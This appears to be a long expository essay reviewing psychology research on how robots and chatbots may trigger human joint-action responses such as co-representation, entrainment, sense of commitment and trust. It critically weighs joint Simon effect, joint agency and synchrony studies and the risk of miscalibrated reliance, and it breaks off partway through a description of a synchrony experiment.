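# Risks when AI systems recruit human joint-action instincts

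## What joint action is, and how a machine could exploit it

In psychology, a joint action is two or more agents coordinating what they do in space and time to bring about a change in the world. Two people carrying a heavy table through a house are a standard example. Neither can lift it alone, so each has to walk at a pace the other can keep. When they reach a closed door, the person nearer it opens it while the other takes more of the weight. They do most of this without discussing it, and much of it without deciding to. *Joint Action* (Vesper, Abramova and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve mechanisms that make such coordination possible, from feeling the partner's push through the furniture to conventions about who should bear more of the load.

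Robots, voice assistants and chatbots now take part in tasks structured like joint action between people, and some of them trigger some of the same responses. Roboticists often want this, because a person who adjusts to a robot works with it more smoothly. But a response that suits a human partner may not suit a machine. Someone who treats the machine as a colleague may rely on it more than its reliability warrants, feel bound to it, or become easier for its operator to influence.

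The definition is broad: it requires no promise and no particular kind of mind, so a person and a robot arm can satisfy it. Some philosophers require more. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) starts from the contrast between people walking together and two strangers who happen to walk down a street at the same speed. On Margaret Gilbert's view, the strangers are not walking together because they lack a commitment to a shared goal. According to *Theoretical & Motor Aspects*, a talk on how to define joint action, Michael Bratman and John Searle do not make commitment a condition. The broad definition is practical for studying machines because researchers can ask what a person feels towards a robot without first settling whether the robot is capable of commitment.

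### Three mechanisms

Co-representation is keeping the partner's part of a task in mind as if it were an option for oneself, which helps people predict what the partner will do. Vesper and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of people had to jump forward over different distances and land at the same moment. They could neither see nor hear each other, but each could time the jump by knowing how far the partner had to go. Co-representation can also waste effort, since people memorise words on a list that only their partner needs. It is usually measured by the joint Simon effect, in which a response slows when a stimulus appears on the partner's side in a task split between two agents. Miss, Santharuban and colleagues (2026), in *To Merge or not*, point out that co-representation helps partners who must do the same thing at once but can hinder partners whose parts are complementary,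 so good cooperation depends on switching it on and off. Researchers disagree about how much people usually represent. The experiments in *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?* suggest that people may keep the two parts separate in mind and combine them into one plan only when the task rewards it.

Entrainment is the drift of one agent's timing, movement or speech towards the partner's. *Psychological Research on Joint Action* (Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz, 2011) distinguishes planned coordination, in which people act on an idea of the result they want, from emergent coordination, in which perceiving a movement and making one are so closely coupled that people come to act alike without a plan. Entrainment is one source of emergent coordination. *Doing Duo*, a case study of a dance piece, cites two well-studied examples: people in conversation begin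 to sway together, and people out walking fall into step. For the table carriers, entrainment means fewer jolts and makes the next step easier to predict. Synchrony, which is moving or sounding at the same time and rate as a partner, can result from entrainment, but also from an instruction or a metronome. Entrainment in words, grammar or style during a conversation is called linguistic alignment, and it is the form open to a chatbot, which has no body.

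The sense of commitment is a graded motivation to keep doing one's part because a partner seems to rely on it, whether or not one believes one is obliged. For example, someone helping to carry a table upstairs will hold on with aching arms a little longer than she would with a load of her own. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, explain that this motivation helps people coordinate because it makes them predictable enough to rely on, even though their wishes and interests fluctuate. It wouldn't be sensible to pick up one end of a table too heavy for one person without expecting the other end to stay up.

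### Feeling bound and being bound

Unlike any of the above, a normative commitment is an actual obligation to a partner. It arises when one person gives an undertaking, such as a promise, and the other acknowledges it. *The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) gives an example in which Susie says she will pick up the children from school, Jennifer accepts, and both know that this has happened. Susie then has an obligation to Jennifer to pick them up, whatever Susie feels about it.

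Susie either gave an undertaking or she didn't, but the sense of commitment comes in degrees. Michael and colleagues adapt a case of Gilbert's in which two factory workers, Polly and Pam, smoke together every afternoon without ever having agreed to. If Polly misses a day after three weeks, she may feel that she owes Pam a slight explanation. After three years, she will feel this much more strongly. The sense of commitment can also arise without anyone intending it. If Victor is standing beside the buttons in a lift when Carla comes running, he may feel committed to holding the door, although he has done nothing except stand there.

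The two also part company over belief, and here the most useful case for thinking about machines involves a dog. Sam, tidying the living room, picks up a ball. His dog Woofer bounds over, ready to play. Sam had no such plan and would deny that he has promised anything, yet he may feel that he ought to throw the ball. If a dog can produce this feeling, then so perhaps can a robot, and Michael and Salice build their proposal on that possibility. They leave open whether a robot can really make or receive a commitment and ask only whether people will behave as though it could. In 2016 this was a hypothesis, which they supported with analogies and with reports that people confide in robots they do not believe to be conscious. It does have an awkward consequence. Telling a user that she owes the machine nothing may change very little, because she may agree and carry on. (A real obligation can exist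 nearby, of course. A patient who has promised a clinic to do her exercises with its robot owes something to the clinic.)

When a person appears to be relying on you, that is fairly good evidence that they are. Someone who waits at the corner is usually waiting for you. But a machine's designer chooses which signs of reliance it shows. Rackham, a robot guide at the Space City museum between 2002 and 2005, told visitors that it would take them to their destination. Fernandez Castro and colleagues suggest that such a guide could also move back and forth to show it is still committed to the task. These signals help visitors find the exhibit they want, but they would work equally well on a route chosen to take visitors past the gift shop.

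### Trust, and how much of it a machine deserves

A sense of commitment concerns what a person does for a partner, while trust concerns what she expects to get. *Trust in automation*, an influential review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. It treats reliance as behaviour. A person can feel committed without trust, as when she keeps helping a robot that she considers hopeless. She can also trust a satnav completely and have no qualms about switching it off mid-sentence. Trust and the sense of commitment are closer when someone feels that a machine is committed to her. Michael and Salice imagine a man who counts on his phone for the address of a party and, when the battery dies, is angry with it as though it had betrayed him. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated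 Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) distinguishes trust from mere reliance on an object by the possibility of feeling betrayed.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. For robots and chatbots, it is useful to widen this slightly and call trust miscalibrated when people rely on a system more or less than its reliability and purposes warrant.

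Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right, and a user follows 90 of them. If she cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones, she will on average follow 63 right recommendations and 27 wrong ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which reports experiments with an assistant that was right 71% of the time, distinguishes two kinds of error. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that users switch to, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that they do not switch to. The paper counts only cases in which the user initially disagreed with the assistant. If we simplify by applying the same fractions to all 100 cases, over-reliance is 27 in 30, or 90%, and under-reliance is 7 in 70, or 10%.

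If she follows 70 recommendations to match the machine's 70% accuracy, but still cannot tell right ones from wrong ones, she will follow 49 right ones and 21 wrong ones, and reject 21 that were right. Matching the machine's accuracy in this way does not improve her judgement. This is why *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, ties calibration to recognising when a system is reliable and when it is not.

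The figures also leave out how well she would have done alone, which affects whether the same rate of reliance helps or hurts her. Suppose she follows 90 recommendations as before and decides the other ten herself. If she is normally right 80% of the time, she makes 71 correct decisions instead of 80. If she is normally right half the time, she makes 68 instead of 50.

Accuracy is only part of what a user needs to judge. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a proposal by Lee and Moray that trust depends on a system's performance, how well people understand its workings, and its makers' purpose in building it. A fraudster's chatbot may answer every factual question correctly, but trusting it is still a mistake. Calibration is also sometimes hard to define at all. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that the idea presupposes a known right answer and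 a stable standard, whereas an AI system may alter the beliefs, preferences or goals by which the user would judge it. This objection is strongest for companion chatbots. There is no known right number of evenings a week to spend talking to one, and a few months of talking may change what the user wants from an evening.

### What "automatic" can mean

Researchers often call such responses automatic, but the word has several meanings. In *Automaticity*, a review of the concept, Moors (2016) explains that an automatic process may be fast, may be unconscious, may need little attention, may start without the person intending it, or may continue when she wants to stop it. Moors argues that these features need not occur together and advises anyone who calls a process automatic to say which they mean. With machine partners, it also matters whether the response stays the same when the person knows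 that the partner is a machine.

A response can be unintended and take effort to overcome, yet occur only because a person has taken on a task. *Stimulus-Response Conflict Tasks and Their Use in Clinical Psychology* describes people who must press a right-hand key when they see an arrow pointing left. The arrow briefly activates the wrong response, against their intention, and they need some control to avoid the error. The same people feel no urge to press anything when they see an arrow outside the laboratory.

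Co-representation shows a similar mixture. In a study completed by 30 children between two and four years old, Miss and colleagues found the effect strongest in the youngest, and so called it a likely early default. That fits a response that needs no intention and little sophistication. In adults, however, they note that the effect is often weak, and most of the experiments they cite on this found it more pronounced when people believed their partner was acting intentionally. A response can therefore start automatically and still depend on what a person believes about the partner. Sam's feeling, by contrast, persists even though he believes he owes the dog nothing, but he can still put the ball in a drawer.

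These differences affect which safeguards will protect users. A notice that the partner is an AI can weaken a response that depends on what the user believes about the partner, but will do little otherwise. A pause before an important decision helps if the response is fast but can be overridden with effort. If neither knowledge nor effort can check the response, the remaining option is to change how the machine behaves. "Instinct" is a convenient word for all these responses, but it suggests that their features always occur together, whereas each feature needs to be tested separately.

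### From trigger to harm

An experiment in which people fall into step with a robot does not show that the robot endangers anyone. For a case to establish a risk, four links have to hold:

1. The machine triggers the response.
2. The response changes the person's behaviour, in some way that goes beyond the laboratory measure of the response itself.
3. The change exceeds what the machine warrants, given its reliability and its purposes.
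4. The person is worse off as a result.

People who act together often feel some joint control over the outcome, but this first step in the chain may not occur when the partner is a machine. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that Obhi and Hall looked for this feeling in people partnered with a computer and did not find the implicit effect that appears between two humans. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine*, a review of research on how people predict a partner's actions, likewise argues that findings about human pairs do not simply carry over to human-machine pairs.

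When the response does occur, its only effect may be a slightly slower key press. Even trust, which is much closer to a decision, only guides reliance. Lee and See stress that operators may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. The evidence that acting together changes behaviour is better for interactions between people. *Turning on the we-mode* (Sarabi, Gillebaart and de Ridder, 2025) reviewed 34 studies and linked joint action to trust, cooperation and commitment. It describes the effects as medium to large, but it counts a Cohen's *d* of 0.2 as medium. That is a gap between two group averages of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual convention. All the studies used laboratory tasks, mostly with pairs, and the search excluded robotics. The review makes it plausible that a machine that triggered the same responses would change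 what people do, but testing this would require experiments with machines.

A change in behaviour may also be an improvement. Someone who trusts a robot more after working in rhythm with it may have trusted it too little before and about the right amount now. For this reason, Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies that raised or lowered trust without comparing it with what the system could do, and kept 96 of more than 1,000 papers. Showing that a robot's friendly manner produces *too much* trust requires the same comparison.

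Feeling more commitment to a machine than one owes it is not always harmful. Michael and Salice hope that patients will take their pills regularly because they have made a commitment to a robot nurse. If this works, a patient will do something for the robot's sake that she does not owe it, and she will be healthier as a result. The same feeling could keep a lonely subscriber paying for an app that does her no good. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out what happens to people after the session ends, but there is little evidence on this. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field study among their 96 papers, and Sarabi and colleagues found none among their 34.

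Evidence of harm does not prove the earlier links either. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew could misplace their reliance on the equipment without feeling any bond with it. Likewise, when a chatbot user is harmed, a joint-action response may have contributed, or the user may simply have believed something false.

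## Sharing a reaction-time task with a robot

Most of the evidence that people co-represent a machine's part of a task comes from a simple key-pressing exercise. A shape appears on a screen, someone presses a key, and a computer records the delay in milliseconds. People can do well without keeping track of a partner. If they track a robot partner anyway, the robot has triggered that tracking, and any case for a risk has to start by showing that this happens.

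### How the task works

In the basic version, the Simon task, one person sits at a screen with a key under each hand. She presses the left key for a square and the right key for a diamond. The shapes appear at random on the left or right of the screen, and she can't quite ignore their position, though she is supposed to. A square on the left is on the same side as its key, but a square on the right primes her to press the right key, and she has to resolve that conflict before she presses the left one. The resulting delay is the Simon effect. Liepelt (2014), in *Interacting hands*, measured it at 19 milliseconds in 24 students.

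In a second version of the task, she has only the left key, which she presses for squares, and she does nothing for diamonds. The effect usually disappears because she has no right-hand response for the position to prime. In Liepelt's experiment it shrank to 7 milliseconds. In a third version, a second person sits beside her and presses the right key for diamonds. Her own task is unchanged, but the effect returns. This is called the joint Simon effect, and in Liepelt's experiment it was 18 milliseconds.

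Sebanz, Knoblich and Prinz introduced the shared version of the task in 2003. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine* describes their first experiment, which used pictures of a hand pointing left, right or straight ahead, with a red or green ring on its finger. Each person responded to one colour of ring. The pointing direction was irrelevant to the task, but people responded more slowly when the finger pointed at the other person's side. Sebanz and her colleagues concluded that each person represents the partner's action as if it were their own. Stenzel, Chinellato and colleagues (2013), in *How deeply do we include robotic agents in the self?*, explain that some further findings fit this conclusion. A companion who sat there without responding produced no effect, but the effect persisted when people could not see their partner or could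 not hear the partner's key presses.

Liepelt also tried the task without a human partner. He put a rubber hand on the left-hand button, and a device pulled its index finger down whenever a square appeared. Participants pressed the right-hand button for diamonds. The 31 with usable data took 357 milliseconds on average when the shape appeared on their own side and 366 when it appeared on the rubber hand's side. In a separate experiment with human partners, the difference was also 9 milliseconds (352 and 361).

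In nine milliseconds, about 2.5% of the response time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 centimetres. Researchers can detect such a delay only by averaging over many key presses. In Liepelt's first experiment, people responded faster overall when they shared the task (391 milliseconds) than when they did their half alone (417 milliseconds).

Some of the 9-millisecond effect may have nothing to do with the rubber hand or any other partner. Neither the rubber-hand experiment nor the one with human partners tested people doing their half of the task alone, and the students in the first experiment had shown a 7-millisecond effect with nobody beside them.

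### Robots and computers in the second seat

The best-known robot experiment is in *When Humanoid Robots Become Human-Like Interaction Partners* (Stenzel, Chinellato and colleagues, 2012). The robot, Tombatossals, was a humanoid torso with cameras for eyes and a three-fingered hand. It sat on the right and pressed a key for diamonds, while each of 48 Spanish students sat on the left and pressed a key for squares. The robot responded in 371 milliseconds on average and made two mistakes in every block of 128 trials, so its performance resembled a person's.

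The experimenters introduced the robot differently to two groups, according to *Effect of virtual interactions through avatar agents on the joint Simon effect* (Harada, Arima and Okada, 2025). They told one group that the robot spotted its targets through cameras, interpreted its surroundings with a neural network and pressed the button by its own intelligence. They told the other group that it was passively controlled. The joint Simon effect appeared only in the first group. The second group's description was more accurate, because an experimenter behind a panel listened for a tone and triggered every one of the robot's key presses.

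If this result held generally, telling users accurately what the machine is would help protect them, because it would be enough to stop them co-representing it. An earlier experiment with an unseen partner points the same way. The effect appeared only in participants who believed the partner in the other room was a person, although a computer program was responding in every case.

Wen and Hsieh (2015), in *Neuroimaging of the joint Simon effect with believed biological and non-biological co-actors*, used a similar design but got a different result. Each of the 36 participants met a supposed fellow participant, practised the shared task beside them for 16 trials, and then went into a brain scanner. In one run, participants believed this person was responding from outside the scanning room, and the two spoke over an intercom beforehand to make the story convincing. In another run, the experimenters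 told participants their partner was a computer. In both runs, a program generated the partner's responses after a random delay of 300 to 450 milliseconds.

Position slowed people's responses with both partners, and the statistical evidence was stronger for the computer. It did not reliably slow them when they did the task alone, although the test for whether the effect differed between the three conditions narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.056). Brain scans showed that part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with thinking about other people's beliefs and intentions, was more active when participants thought they were working with a person. Participants evidently registered the difference between a person and a computer, but position still slowed them with the computer. One possible explanation is that everyone had already done the task in a practice session with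 someone sitting on their left, and may have kept thinking of the left as the partner's side.

Researchers have also tried to make a robot seem more human by having it talk to people first. In one experiment, each participant shared the task with two robots, only one of which had talked with them beforehand. The effect appeared with both robots and was no larger with the one that had talked. A second experiment tested the two conditions in separate groups and added a group with a human partner. The conversation again made no difference, and the effect did not differ between robot and human partners. Moving in time with a robot did not change the effect either.

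Evidence on voice assistants suggests that how they are described affects how people respond to them. In *Exploring Human-Like Behavior Explanation on AI Speaker Recognition*, Nishizaki and Uchitani (2023) introduced an AI speaker to older and younger people as either human-like or machine-like. They concluded from the Simon effects they observed that the human-like description made people see the speaker as more of a social partner. The Psychonomic Society's *Reluctance against the machine* describes a related experiment in which people learned associations between items and responses by watching a partner, but only when they believed the partner was human.

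These results don't support a general rule about disclosure, because telling people that a robot is a mere mechanism sometimes removes the effect, while telling them that their partner is a computer sometimes doesn't. Differences between the machines may explain part of this inconsistency. Harada and colleagues discuss a later humanoid that produced the effect even when an algorithm controlled it, and suggest that this may be because it looked more human than Tombatossals. That is a guess, since none of those studies varied the robot's appearance while holding everything else constant.

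The comparison with working alone weakens Harada and colleagues' conclusion that avatars produce the joint Simon effect. In their experiment, pairs of students in separate rooms controlled box-headed avatars in virtual reality and reached out to touch virtual buttons. With a partner's avatar present, the students took 805 milliseconds when the target was on their own side and 821 when it was on the other. Alone, they took 799 and 809. Harada and colleagues based their conclusion on the fact that the 16-millisecond effect with a partner was statistically reliable and the 10-millisecond effect without one was not. But a direct test found no statistically reliable difference between the two effects. With only 18 participants and eight repetitions of each type of trial, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

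### A partner or a landmark

The disagreement about robots is part of a larger one about what the joint Simon effect measures. On the social account, people represent their partner's action, or the rule their partner is following, and this gives them a second response that can conflict with their own. In the strictest version of this account, people do this only with other people, perhaps because the tendency evolved to help humans cooperate. On the rival account, referential coding, the effect does not require a partner.

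*The joint Simon effect* (2014), a review, argues for referential coding, which explains the effect by how people represent their own actions. Someone with only one key has no need to think of it as the left key. When something noticeable happens beside her, such as another person pressing a key, she has to distinguish her own action from that event. Location is the most convenient difference, so she starts to code her key as "left". A shape on the right then conflicts with that code and slows her down. This explanation doesn't require her to know or care what the other person is doing.

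*Joint Simon effects for non-human co-actors* (Stenzel and Liepelt, 2015) reviews experiments in which the joint Simon effect appeared when researchers replaced the partner with a Japanese waving cat, a rotating clock or a ticking metronome. None of these objects had a task that participants could represent. Yet other researchers had found no effect with a wooden hand, which looks far more like a human partner than a cat does. Stenzel and Liepelt noticed that the wooden hand had responded only to its own stimulus, as a human partner would, whereas the cat had waved and the metronome had ticked throughout. The constant movement may have been harder to ignore.

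To find out, they put either a human hand or a waving cat on the left of the screen and had it move either continuously or only when a green dot appeared. Thirty-two students responded to red dots on the right. Across this and three further experiments, the effect was larger when the partner took turns than when it moved continuously, so constant distraction could not explain the earlier results. Whether the partner was human made no difference, and cats, wooden hands and scrambled patterns all produced the effect.

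The turn-taking result matters most for machines people actually use, since turn-taking is built into assembly-line robots and assistants that answer when spoken to. Stenzel and Liepelt suggest that taking turns might enlarge the effect because the timing makes the partner's actions more like one's own, and because people tend to see agency in anything that responds to events as they happen. A designer could therefore strengthen the effect without giving the machine a face or claiming that it has a mind.

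Referential coding also explains why posture matters. With the rubber hand at the edge of the monitor, Liepelt's participants showed an effect of 12 milliseconds when their own hand was at the monitor too, and 6 milliseconds when it was on their knee, although their task and their partner's task stayed the same. If people practise responding to shapes on the opposite side before they share the task, the joint Simon effect reverses. *The joint Simon effect* reports that this reversal survives a change of partner but disappears when the same two people swap seats, which suggests that people represent where the actions happen rather than who performs them.

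However, quite a lot of evidence suggests that the partner's social characteristics matter. The effect occurs with friendly partners but not with intimidating ones. *Does implicit mentalizing involve the representation of others' mental state content?* cites findings that it is stronger between romantic partners than between friends, and stronger with members of one's own group than with outsiders. In another experiment, a wooden hand produced the effect only in people who had just watched a scene from Disney's *Pinocchio*. This is hard to explain if the hand only marks the left side of the screen, because watching a film clip shouldn't change how well it does that.

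Defenders of referential coding reply that the more a partner resembles you, the harder it is to tell the partner's actions from your own, and the more you have to rely on location to separate them. A friend, a fellow group member or a puppet that has recently seemed alive would then enlarge the effect even if participants don't represent the partner's task. But this makes the account difficult to refute, because almost any social influence can be redescribed as an influence on similarity. Evidence that friendliness or humanness matters then no longer favors either side.

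A better test of the social account is whether the effect depends on what people know about the partner's task, since they must know what the task is to represent it. *When co-action eliminates the Simon effect* reports that this knowledge was neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect. In some conditions, where participants did not know the partner's position, sharing the task made the interference disappear, as if they could leave the other response to the other person. The social account does not easily explain these results. In their second experiment, with 44 students, Harada and colleagues showed people where their partner was looking. This should have helped them follow what the partner was thinking, but it did not enlarge the effect.

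*A four-level meta-analysis and review of the joint Simon effect* combines 274 measurements of the effect from 80 studies, with 7,042 participants in 186 samples. Many of the measurements come from the same people or the same study, so the analysis uses a multilevel model to account for similarities between them. The overall effect size was 0.60, and it was 0.72 in the 52 measurements that followed the original design. The paper also examines which study features went with larger effects. It concludes that the effect at least partly reflects a social representation of the partner, and it supports continuing to use the effect as a measure of how far people integrate others with themselves.

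An effect of 0.60 can be small in practical terms because it is in standardised units. These compare an effect with how much results vary, so a very short delay can produce a high value if most people show it. Stenzel and colleagues (2013) reported an average effect of 5 milliseconds with Tombatossals across both descriptions of the robot. Dividing that by its spread across participants gives about 0.5. The same calculation for the 9-millisecond effect with the rubber hand gives about 1.3, but this does not mean that people felt more than twice as close to the rubber hand.

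The meta-analysis makes it very unlikely that the joint Simon effect is a fluke, but it does less to settle the cause. Comparisons between studies can be confounded. Stenzel and Liepelt found, for example, that experiments with wooden hands differed from experiments with cats in timing as well as in the kind of partner. Calling the effect "at least partly" social also leaves room for a good deal of referential coding. Each account may explain part of the few-millisecond effect, and they will often predict the same thing for a robot, which is usually both a noticeable object and something like a partner.

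### Feeling in control together

Key presses measure only indirectly what people experience when they act with a machine. Other research examines the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its results, which people can share with a partner. Researchers usually look for it by testing for intentional binding. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they produced the tone deliberately, and in joint action the same can happen when their partner produced it.

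As described earlier, Obhi and Hall did not find the implicit sign of joint agency when the partner was a computer. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, asked people to report when they or the humanoid robot iCub had acted. Participants did show signs of agency over iCub's actions, and these were stronger in people who were more inclined to attribute intentions to robots before the experiment.

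In *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency*, Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) found that participants experienced joint agency with the robot iCub when the researchers introduced it as an intentional agent, but not when they introduced it as a mechanical artefact. Brain recordings suggested this may be because people predicted the sounds or other results of the supposedly intentional robot's actions about as accurately as the results of their own. The findings closely parallel those of the Tombatossals experiment and again suggest that describing a robot accurately could weaken the response.

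In 2026 most of the same team published *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues in the sense of joint agency*, which complicates this. Participants worked with another person in one session and with a robot controlled by a person in two others. The researchers told them about the human control in one robot session and said in the other that the robot was pre-programmed. Participants' time estimates and brain responses did not differ between their own actions and their partner's, whether the partner was a human or the robot. Navare and colleagues infer that human-like movement may be enough to produce joint agency, whatever people believe about the robot's intentions.

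If so, disclosing that a partner is a robot would offer little protection when the robot moves like a person. The inference is shaky, though, because it rests on not finding differences. The experiment also had no robot that moved in an unhuman way, so it cannot show that the movement was responsible. In an exploratory analysis, people also seemed to disengage from the action sooner with the robot than with the human.

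In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) tested physical cooperation more directly. Two people sat on either side of a screen, each holding a motorised arm. The arms steered a single cursor, which always sat midway between the two hand positions, and each person felt a pull towards it when the other moved elsewhere. They had to move together to press a virtual button. A tone sounded 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds after the press, and they estimated the delay. In other blocks, each person worked alone or shared the cursor with a computer.

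Binding was no stronger with a human partner than with the computer. Within human pairs, however, people who reported more control showed stronger binding, and their movements suggested that they were leading. This pattern did not appear with the computer. By contrast, in an earlier experiment on shared physical control that Woolford and Suzuki discuss, binding was weaker with a computer even though participants had come to believe it was human. Participants' beliefs about their partner and their measured binding therefore differed in the opposite direction from the one Navare and colleagues suggest in 2026.

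These contradictions may arise partly because binding does not measure agency very well. Woolford and Suzuki describe a virtual-reality experiment in which people showed the same shortening of time when they only watched a copy of their own arm press a key. They did nothing, so the shortening must have come from seeing a cause followed by its effect. Even when binding reflects agency, it doesn't reveal what kind. *Sense of agency in joint action*, a critical review, points out that binding to a partner's actions could mean that a person feels control over the partner's action as well as her own, or that she feels the two are acting as a unit. Only the second would be a "we" that includes the robot.

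### From milliseconds to trust

None of these studies tests whether people who show a larger joint Simon effect with a machine trust, obey or rely on it more. The binding experiments have the same limitation. Both sets of studies examine whether a machine triggers a response, but not whether that response affects what people do outside the task.

The closest thing to a test is the 2013 analysis of the Tombatossals data. After the task, 47 of the students described their relationship with the robot by choosing one of six pictures of two circles, ranging from far apart to heavily overlapping. On average, they chose circles that nearly touched but did not overlap. Stenzel and colleagues expected students with a larger joint Simon effect to choose more overlap, because a study of Buddhists and atheists sharing the task with other people had linked the effect to felt closeness. They found no significant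 correlation overall (*r* = −0.22) or among the men. Among the 24 women, the correlation was strongly negative (*r* = −0.55), so women whose responses the robot affected more tended to feel less close to it.

The negative correlation comes from a small subgroup and deserves little weight until someone replicates it. The overall result is more useful, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Each student responded to about 256 squares, half of them on her own side of the screen. If her individual response times had a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, which would not be unusual, chance alone would put an error of about 7.5 milliseconds on her score, more than the average effect of 5 milliseconds. With scores this noisy, the study could easily miss a real connection between the effect and people's feelings.

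Stenzel and colleagues preferred the reaction-time measure because of this mismatch, reasoning that people may integrate a robot's actions without being aware of it. They even suggested that indirect measures may be the only adequate way to test new robots. That conclusion is premature, because although the two measures may disagree because people lack insight into their own minds, they may also disagree because a slower key press has little to do with how people regard a robot. The second possibility is hard to dismiss, since people can show the full effect with the waving cat, an object that offers them nothing to trust.

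It wouldn't be difficult to design an experiment to test whether co-representing a machine leads people to over-rely on it. One group would share the task with a robot, and another would do it alone beside the same robot, idle but in view. The robot would then give both groups advice that was right about 70% of the time. If the first group followed more of the wrong advice, and the people with the largest joint Simon effects followed the most, that would be some evidence of over-reliance caused by co-representation. Measuring the individual effects well enough would take far more than 256 key presses from each person.

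## Moving in time with a robot

Researchers who study shared rhythm address the question that the key-press experiments left open. After participants have moved in time with a machine, researchers ask whether they like and trust it. Some researchers also give participants money and observe how they use it. The results often conflict.

### How two rhythms lock together

*Work together, move together*, a study of cooperation and rapport, uses the principles of coupled oscillators to explain why walkers fall into step. Coupled oscillators are things that repeat a cycle and affect each other's timing; the classic example is pendulum clocks on a shared beam.

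A simple model shows how it happens. Suppose a robot takes 2 steps a second and the woman beside it, walking alone, would take 1.9. If she ignored the robot, she would fall a tenth of a step further behind every second. But suppose the sight and sound of its steps make her speed up when she is behind. Let φ be the gap between them, measured as an angle so that 360° is one whole step. The gap then changes at the rate

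*d* − *k* sin φ

where *d* is the difference between their preferred tempos (0.1 steps a second) and *k* is the strongest pull that the robot's rhythm has on her (say, 0.2). The gap stops growing when sin φ equals *d*/*k*, or 0.5, which puts it at 30°. From then on they walk at the same rate, and her foot lands about 40 milliseconds after the robot's. If she preferred 1.7 steps a second, *d* would exceed *k*, and she would keep drifting in and out of step.

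This robot never adjusts its timing, so only the woman can adjust hers. When two people move together, both usually adjust, which lets them synchronize across a wider difference in tempo. A robot that copies its user can synchronize with her without changing her movements at all, so their synchrony alone doesn't show that she has been drawn towards the robot's rhythm.

To create synchrony, experimenters typically have people march in step, tap to the same metronome, dance with the same movements or sing together, according to *The cultural evolutionary trade-off of ritualistic synchrony*. A control group acts out of time or gets no instruction about timing. Researchers can check whether partners are in sync by comparing when they move. The virtual-reality drumming program in *GrooVR* (Cross, Nixon and colleagues, 2025) gives each drum hit a full score if it falls within 0.2 seconds of the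 partner's, nothing if the player misses the beat, and a partial score otherwise. This standard is generous, since at two beats a second, 0.2 seconds is 40% of the time between beats.

### Why moving together might lead to liking

*A Narrative Review Examining the Utility of Interpersonal Synchrony* describes two experiments, with 44 and 74 students, in which those who tapped their fingers in closer synchrony with an experimenter liked the experimenter more. Psychologists have proposed several explanations.

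One explanation is that synchrony blurs the boundary between oneself and the other person. When you clap, you predict what you will see, hear and feel, and you recognise the clap as yours because the sensations you predicted arrive on time. If someone else claps at the same moment, their clap fits the prediction too. Rennung and Göritz (2016), in *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony*, describe the theory that this makes it harder for people to mentally separate themselves from each other, so they extend to the other person some of the favour they show themselves. Another explanation is that moving alike makes people seem similar. Relatives and members of the same group tend to behave alike, so people may treat a stranger who moves as they do like a relative or group member.

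A third possibility is that people notice they have coordinated well. *Let's Dance Together* tests a model in which people who share the goal of moving together get immediate feedback that they are succeeding, which encourages them to cooperate again. Cross, Wilson and Golonka (2016), in *How Moving Together Brings Us Together*, found that other kinds of coordination could also make people more cooperative, and that closer coordination did not predict more cooperation. The second finding counts against the blurring theory, because better timing ought to blur the boundary more.

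The explanation matters a lot when the partner is a machine. If blurring or similarity is responsible, the machine can gain trust through good timing alone, and that trust has no connection with its reliability. If success is responsible, the trust has some basis because the machine has done its part, but keeping good time is not evidence that it can do other things well, such as give advice about pensions.

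Romero-Naranjo (2026), in *Beyond unison*, develops the idea of success into a theory about individual partners. People who make music together can hear who holds their part when others falter, and on this theory they later cooperate more with those players. Visible effort should make steadiness a better sign of commitment. The theory is largely untested, but it suggests a specific way to misjudge a machine. A drum machine never loses the beat and makes no effort to keep it, so anyone who judged it as she would a human drummer would see commitment where there was none. (An artificial drummer that adapts to its partner could at least appear to be trying.)

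Synchrony can also make cooperation harder. The Center for Mind and Culture's *Rhythm, Synchrony and Complex Social Coordination* describes an experiment by Wood and Caldwell-Harris in which groups swung pendulums in or out of time and then wrote sentences together, taking turns and playing different roles. By several measures, the synchronised groups felt less affiliation and more conflict, and they did worse at the writing. Wood and Caldwell-Harris suggest that blurred boundaries made it harder to play separate roles. People and robots also usually have separate roles when they work together.

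### Machines that keep time

The clearest rise in reported trust came from a machine that looked nothing like a person. For *In Sync* (2023), Bartkowski, Nowak and colleagues built a flexible one-metre rod on a 90-centimetre stand. Each of the 51 participants wore a motion sensor on their back and spent three minutes alone with the device. For a third of them, the rod copied their bending after a slight delay. For the others, it either moved at random or swayed regularly from side to side.

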